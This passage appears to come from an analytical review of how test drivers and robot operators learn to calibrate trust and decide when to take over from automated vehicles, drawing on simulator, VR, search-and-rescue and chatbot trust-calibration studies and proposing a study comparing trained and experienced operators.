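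After the first block, both VR groups reported more trust than the untrained group, and the VR groups' ratings then stayed about the same. Average trust rose from 3.73 to 5.18 in the untrained group and from 4.13 to 5.39 in the video group. By the end of the third block, trust did not differ significantly between the four groups.

An hour of good training gave people a head start of one or two takeovers. That matters little if takeovers are frequent and harmless, because the untrained group caught up within one session, but it could matter a great deal for a rare and dangerous failure, when an operator may get only one chance to respond.

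Ebnali and colleagues describe the VR groups' steady trust as better calibrated, but it could have been steady and wrong, since the experiment didn't compare the ratings with what the vehicle could handle. They also acknowledge that participants came to expect failures, which would be much rarer on real roads. For a test driver, the bigger limitation is that the vehicle always alerted the driver to the problem, because noticing that a vehicle hasn't detected a cyclist is a different skill from responding quickly to a request.

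Relying on a single lesson is risky, because even the best group got about five of the 15 questions on the knowledge test wrong immediately after the training.

### Teaching drivers where the automation works

Knowing where a system works is closer to what an operator needs. In *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, Merriman, Revell and Plant compared three equal groups from a sample of 45 British drivers to study training on when it is safe to switch on a vehicle's automation. One group had no training, one read an owner's manual, and one took an online course with 20 video clips. After each clip, drivers on the course answered questions about the road conditions and received written feedback. They also learned an acronym for the steps in switching the system on.

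All the drivers then faced five situations in a simulator, some safe for the automation and some unsafe. Those who had read the manual or taken the course made better decisions than those with no training. Drivers who had taken the course found the decisions easier than the manual readers did and understood the system's limits more fully, but Merriman and colleagues don't claim that the course led to better decisions than the manual.

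This is good evidence that people can learn some limits without meeting them on the road. However, the researchers defined the limits themselves, so they could give drivers a complete list. A developer can list the limits of its system's operational design domain, but not the faults it hasn't found yet.

Training like this could also make operators too cautious. Seventeen of the 20 clips showed conditions in which the automation was unreliable, so a driver who rejected every clip would have been right 85% of the time. A test of such training therefore needs to include plenty of situations that the vehicle can handle.

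### Telling drivers about malfunctions in advance

Two other simulator experiments tested how telling drivers about a malfunction before it happens affects their trust. The car drove itself along a motorway and overtook slower traffic. For some participants, it malfunctioned partway through, gave a warning, slowed down and stopped safely at the roadside. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale each time the car overtook.

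In the first experiment, all 31 participants had already experienced a malfunction during a practice drive, but nobody had told them why it happened. In the second, half of the 47 participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and they also experienced a malfunction during practice. The rest knew only that the car had a safe mode.

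| Preparation | People who had the malfunction | Trust before it | Just after it | One manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice malfunction, no explanation | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Neither | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Practice malfunction and explanation | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust fell significantly in the two groups that received no explanation, though it recovered almost at once, and it barely changed in the group that received one. Knowing about the malfunctions hadn't significantly lowered trust before the main drive, so a company needn't assume that telling operators about a vehicle's limits will reduce their trust.

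The second experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice malfunction, because the same people had both. Participants in the first experiment had practice without an explanation, and their trust still fell, which suggests that the explanation made the difference. This is weak evidence, because it compares small groups from separate experiments.

It also isn't clear that steady trust was the right response. Someone who knows about the reflections should trust the car less beside a white lorry and about the same elsewhere, but participants rated the car as a whole. The car also announced the malfunction and stopped by itself, so nobody had to spot it. People would have to notice for themselves that a vehicle had overlooked a cyclist, because it would neither warn them nor stop.

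### Watching robots without stepping in

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) let experienced operators see what their robots would do without an operator. The study covers 16 search-and-rescue missions. Four were recordings of earlier runs in caves, and the other 12 were half-hour runs on an outdoor course in Brisbane, where three or four robots searched for 16 objects, including ropes, helmets and a mannequin.

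Two operators took part, each with at least two years and about 100 hours of experience with the system. They first ran a mission in which they could direct the robots. They then watched the robots search the same course autonomously, while safety staff followed on foot with emergency stops. The operators still confirmed what the robots had found.

| Pair of missions | Found with the operator's help | Found without it |
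|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

(Robinson and colleagues print the second total as 81, which seems to include two objects confirmed after time had run out.)

The operators said that watching the robots work alone had helped them trust the robots sooner. One concluded that it was best to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". One person also recalled a separate cave run in which operators who had little confidence in the robots took control, rolled them over and damaged them. A single recollection doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a takeover can cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

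The robots still surprised these very experienced operators. They learned things from a few half-hour runs that they hadn't learned in months with the system, probably in part because they were used to stepping in. According to one operator, the robots had also improved a lot in the previous six to 12 months, so the operators' expectations may have been out of date.

However, more trust wasn't always justified. In mission 6, the robots struggled with a narrow gap and found only half as many objects as they did with an operator's help. An operator who had watched only missions 8 and 12 might well have left them stuck. Robinson and colleagues didn't test whether the operators later made better decisions about when to intervene.

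The method only partly transfers to road vehicles. The robots were on a closed course, each with someone beside it who could stop it, so the operator could safely sit back and watch. On a public road, the operator has to stop the vehicle. A developer could use the method on a test track with a dummy cyclist. On the road, a trainee could sit beside a qualified operator and press a silent button whenever the trainee would have taken over. If the operator then lets the vehicle continue, the trainee finds out whether the takeover was needed.

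### Simulating rare failures

In an afternoon, a simulator can show an operator failures that might take years to encounter on the road. The company first collects serious failures from its vehicles' logs and recreates them in the simulator. Operators then supervise a mix of these scenes and ordinary ones, without knowing which is which. After each scene, they see whether they needed to take over and whether they did so in time.

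In the training experiments, practising takeovers in VR improved people's first response in a different simulator. This gives the method some support but doesn't show that it improves supervision on a real road. The method can also mislead operators in several ways.

The most obvious problem is that failures are far too common in training. Suppose a vehicle mishandles one van in 200. At 20 metres from the van, it is still going straight in 90% of the cases where it is about to fail and 2% of the cases where it will pass safely. As in the earlier example of the cyclist and the van, the operator should take over if the chance of failure is above 0.5%. The table shows the chance of failure an operator would work out using the vehicle's true failure rate, and using the rate in a training course where the vehicle mishandles half the vans.

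| What the vehicle is doing 20 metres before the van | Using the true rate | Using the rate in training |
|---|---|---|
| Still going straight | 18% | 98% |
| Already moving over | 0.05% | 9% |

An operator who uses the true rate takes over only if the vehicle is still going straight. With the training rate, both figures are above the threshold, so the operator takes over at every van. The training therefore causes unnecessary takeovers, even though it taught the operator the right warning sign.

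Simulation is therefore a good way to teach operators what a coming failure looks like, but a simulation course exaggerates how often failures happen. Trainers should tell operators this plainly, and operators need to learn the actual frequency from the vehicle's record.

A company also can't simulate a failure it hasn't discovered. In the earlier example of a vehicle with five rare faults, an operator needed about 2,300 hours to be fairly sure of seeing them all. An operator who had learned three of them in a simulator would still need about 1,840 hours to be fairly sure of seeing the other two. The training saves only a fifth of the time, because most of the wait is for the last one or two faults.

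A simulator may leave out cues that operators use on the road. An experienced operator might feel the vehicle start to slow before seeing that it has. A trainee in a simulator that doesn't move will learn to do without that cue, or to rely on one that exists only on the screen.

### Replaying what the vehicle would have done

After a takeover, a company can use a replay to estimate what the operator prevented. The vehicle records what its sensors detect and what its software is planning. Engineers use this recording to simulate the scene from the moment of the takeover, with the software still driving. The operator predicts the outcome before seeing it, so that a wrong prediction is hard to forget.

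Most of the Chinese test drivers could have gained a lot from such a replay, because the automation shut down when they took over and they couldn't see what it would have done. The search-and-rescue missions suggest that seeing such outcomes can quickly change an experienced operator's mind. But those operators watched real robots, while a replay's accuracy depends on its assumptions.

The hardest assumption is how other people would have reacted if the operator had not intervened. Suppose an operator brakes near the van, and the cyclist sees this and pulls out. A replay that keeps the cyclist's recorded path but lets the vehicle drive on at full speed may show a collision that would never have happened, because the cyclist might have waited. Engineers therefore have to model the cyclist's reaction, and they may get it wrong.

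A replay can also hide the fault that mattered. Engineers sometimes give the driving software a ready-made list of the objects in the scene instead of the raw camera and radar data. The software will then steer around a cyclist whom the cameras would have missed.

It is better to run many replays with slightly different assumptions and report all the results than to give a single verdict. Volvo did something like this when it simulated 20 versions of the Tempe crash. If 97 of 100 replays end safely and three end in a collision, the vehicle would probably have coped without the operator. But if operators are meant to take over when the chance of a collision exceeds 0.5%, the operator was right to do so. A supervisor who called that takeover needless would teach the operator to accept too much risk.

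Even 100 safe replays can't rule out a failure rate well above the threshold, because a vehicle that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 100 safely.

A company that replays only takeovers will also teach its operators to wait longer before taking over, because a careful operator will mostly see that the vehicle would have coped without them. To balance this, the company needs to replay near misses in which the operator did nothing.

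### Handing on other operators' records

New operators can also learn from problems their colleagues have already had. Operators record each event in the same format, and engineers use replays to check whether the vehicle would have failed. Before a shift, new operators get the records for that day's route and software and say where they expect trouble. After the shift, they add what they saw to the records.

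Merriman and colleagues' experiment supports the basic idea, because drivers who only read about the automation's limits made better decisions about it. The video group in Ebnali and colleagues' experiment learned less than the VR groups but still took over faster than people with no training. Neither experiment tested records made by other operators. Both also tested people soon after training, before they had time to forget the material as drivers did in the cruise-control study.

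Raw records can mislead because operators write down problems but rarely record uneventful passes. Suppose vehicles failed 12 times in 6,000 passes through one junction and three times in 100 passes through another. The log would show four times as many failures at the first junction, but the failure rate would be 15 times as high at the second (3% against 0.2%). Every briefing should therefore include the number of passes as well as the number of failures.

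Newcomers also pick up other operators' mistakes from the records. If a nervous operator takes over at every roundabout and logs each takeover as a problem, newcomers will learn to fear roundabouts that the vehicle handles well. A wrong guess about the cause of a problem can spread in the same way. The company can limit this by recording what the operator saw separately from what they think caused it, and by marking which failures a replay has confirmed. It should also withdraw or recheck old records after each update.

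In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), Webb and Hunt propose a similar briefing, training people before a mission on what a robot can do and where it may fail. They leave open whether this works best hours, days or weeks beforehand, which is close to the question developers of autonomous vehicles need to answer.

### Trust that starts from role and reputation

People sometimes have to trust a machine before they know much about it. Researchers call this swift trust, a term from studies of temporary human teams. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as provisional trust based on cues such as a system's role, professionalism and perceived competence. A new test driver might trust a vehicle because the company has a good reputation, the trainer seems relaxed and the display looks polished.

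Swift trust is calibrated only by luck. Suppose one version of the software fails at one van in 100 and another at one in 1,000. If both come from the same company, with the same trainer and display, operators will have the same swift trust in each, and that level of trust can't be right for both.

In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) studied how easily this trust breaks. They recruited 20 members of the public at a venue in Bristol, along with a police officer and a firefighter. Each person searched a room for imaginary gas leaks with two wheeled robots, which the researchers secretly controlled. For half of the participants, the robots stopped responding for three minutes and then worked normally again. These participants reported less trust at the end than the other half did.

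With 11 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. The fall in trust was also reasonable, since a robot that does not respond to calls for three minutes is less useful. The experiment suggests that a few minutes of normal service may not be enough to restore trust, although in the malfunction experiments trust recovered much more quickly when the car had stopped safely.

A firefighter who meets an unfamiliar robot at an emergency may have to rely on swift trust, but a test driver can usually start with low trust, take over early and let the vehicle do more as the evidence comes in. A company therefore has little reason to encourage its operators to form swift trust. It also cannot count on them doing so, since the soldiers with robotic combat vehicles remained distrustful after substantial training.

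### Explanations while the vehicle is driving

A vehicle can also display explanations of its actions during a drive, but an operator with two seconds to decide can't read a paragraph. A simpler signal might help, such as an icon showing that the software has detected a cyclist. If the operator sees a cyclist and the icon doesn't appear, they have a good reason to take over.

Even if the icon appears, the operator can't tell from it whether the vehicle will respond to the cyclist. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the pedestrian but never predicted her path. An "object detected" light could have come on in time and reassured the operator. A display of the vehicle's planned path would be more useful, because it would show whether the software is going to respond.

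Fernando and colleagues propose a system that would use brain activity, heart signals and eye movements to estimate an operator's stress, workload and trust, then adjust the timing and detail of its explanations accordingly. They cite earlier research in which adjusting the level of detail helped novices under a heavy workload but could frustrate experts. Their own paper reports no experiment.

Part of the proposal would be risky in a test vehicle. Fernando and colleagues suggest early, calming explanations when stress is high, and corrective or reassuring ones to recover trust when the system performs poorly. An operator may be stressed because the vehicle is heading for a cyclist, and a calming message then could delay a necessary takeover. An explanation system for test drivers should aim to make their predictions more accurate, even when this lowers their trust.

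### Correcting trust as it drifts

A live calibration aid tries to detect when someone trusts a system too much or too little, and then responds. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built one for a chatbot that answered legal, financial and hiring questions. It estimates the person's trust, H, from whether they accept the chatbot's answers and from their own ratings. It also estimates how trustworthy the chatbot is, M, and calculates the gap:

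gap = H − M.

Both estimates run from 0 to 1. If the gap between them is above a set threshold, the aid classifies the person as overtrusting the chatbot, and if the gap is equally far below zero, as undertrusting it. Either result can trigger a warning and change what the chatbot says next.

Ding and colleagues tested the aid in 15 sessions, with 144 recorded steps. When the chatbot corrected itself, the gap narrowed in all six cases of overtrust. Six successes are limited evidence, because a method that worked only 61% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all six. The gap can also narrow because M rises while the person's trust stays the same. In this test, M came from an observer's judgements, so the result isn't an independent measure of how well the chatbot performed.

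The design had another flaw, which would matter even more in a vehicle. Ding and colleagues found that M started from a general benchmark rather than from evidence about the specific task. Suppose a vehicle handles 99.9% of all situations but only 90% of those with a cyclist beside a van. An operator who correctly puts the chance of success there at 90% has a gap of −0.099 against the general figure, and a sensitive aid would prompt them to trust the vehicle more. If M were set to 90% for that situation, the gap would be zero.

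A live aid for test drivers would therefore need a separate record for each manoeuvre and set of conditions, which takes many vehicles and many hours to collect. A company with those records could instead show them to operators before the shift. It would then not have to guess at operators' trust from moment to moment, but it wouldn't catch an operator whose expectations drift during the day.

### A test that could settle the dispute

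Directly comparing newly trained operators with experienced ones would show whether training can replace months on the road. The study should compare three groups of professional test drivers. The first would be new to the vehicle and spend two or three days on simulated failures, replays and colleagues' records. The second would also be new to the vehicle but receive only a standard introduction. The third would have supervised the vehicle for at least six months.

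Each operator would then supervise scenes that no operator had seen before. The researchers would choose scenes for which repeated simulations had already shown whether the vehicle would fail. Some failures should resemble those covered in training, and others should come from faults the training left out. A test with only familiar faults would favour the trained group and measure little more than how well they remembered the training.

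Before the outcome of each scene was clear, operators would estimate the chance of failure and decide whether to take over. The researchers would then count two kinds of error separately:

- missed takeovers, as a share of the scenes in which the vehicle would fail
- needless takeovers, as a share of the scenes it would handle

Suppose both groups miss 10% of the failures, but experienced operators take over needlessly in 5% of the other scenes and newly trained ones in 30%. Training has made the new operators as safe as the experienced ones only by making them much more cautious. The operators' estimates of whether the vehicle would fail help show why they took over needlessly. An operator who expected no trouble may have been following a rule, while one who expected a failure had misjudged the vehicle.

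The test would need to be fairly large. Suppose experienced operators miss 10% of failures and newly trained ones 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

decisions about failing scenes. If each operator sees ten such scenes, that comes to 20 people per group. But one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, and even a modest correlation of 0.1 between them raises the number to about 38. Few developers could find that many long-experienced operators of a single vehicle, so several companies might have to run the test together.

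Finding no significant difference in a small study wouldn't show that training had replaced experience. The researchers should decide in advance how many extra missed failures they would accept, perhaps two in 100, and then check whether the results rule out a larger increase. Testing for a margin that narrow would require many more decisions than the number calculated above.

The researchers should hide the ten failures among about 200 ordinary scenes, so that operators don't learn to expect one every few minutes. The operators will still be more alert than on a normal shift, so to find out whether quick training makes people careless, the researchers would also have to follow all three groups through several weeks of ordinary work, recording where they look and staging occasional harmless failures on a closed track.

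They would then change the software and repeat the test with new scenes. The update should fix one known fault, introduce another and alter the timing of a familiar manoeuvre, such as when the vehicle moves over for a van. Operators would take the test once before a briefing and once after.

| Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Trained newcomers match experienced operators on all the faults, before and after the update | Training can replace months of experience |
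| They match them only on faults covered in training | Training replaces experience of known limits, but not of unknown ones |
| Experienced operators lead before the update and lose their lead after it | Much of what months teach applies only to one version |
| Experienced operators keep their lead after the update | Months teach something general about how such vehicles fail |
| Trained newcomers do well in the test but miss more failures during ordinary work | Quick training produces knowledge without lasting attention |

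The comparison could still mislead, because people who judge the vehicle badly may leave or lose the job within six months. The experienced group could then be better because of who stayed rather than what they learned. The researchers could check this by following the newcomers who had the standard introduction for six months and testing them again on new scenes. If those who stayed had improved no more than the trained group, months of experience would seem to add little beyond what training provides.
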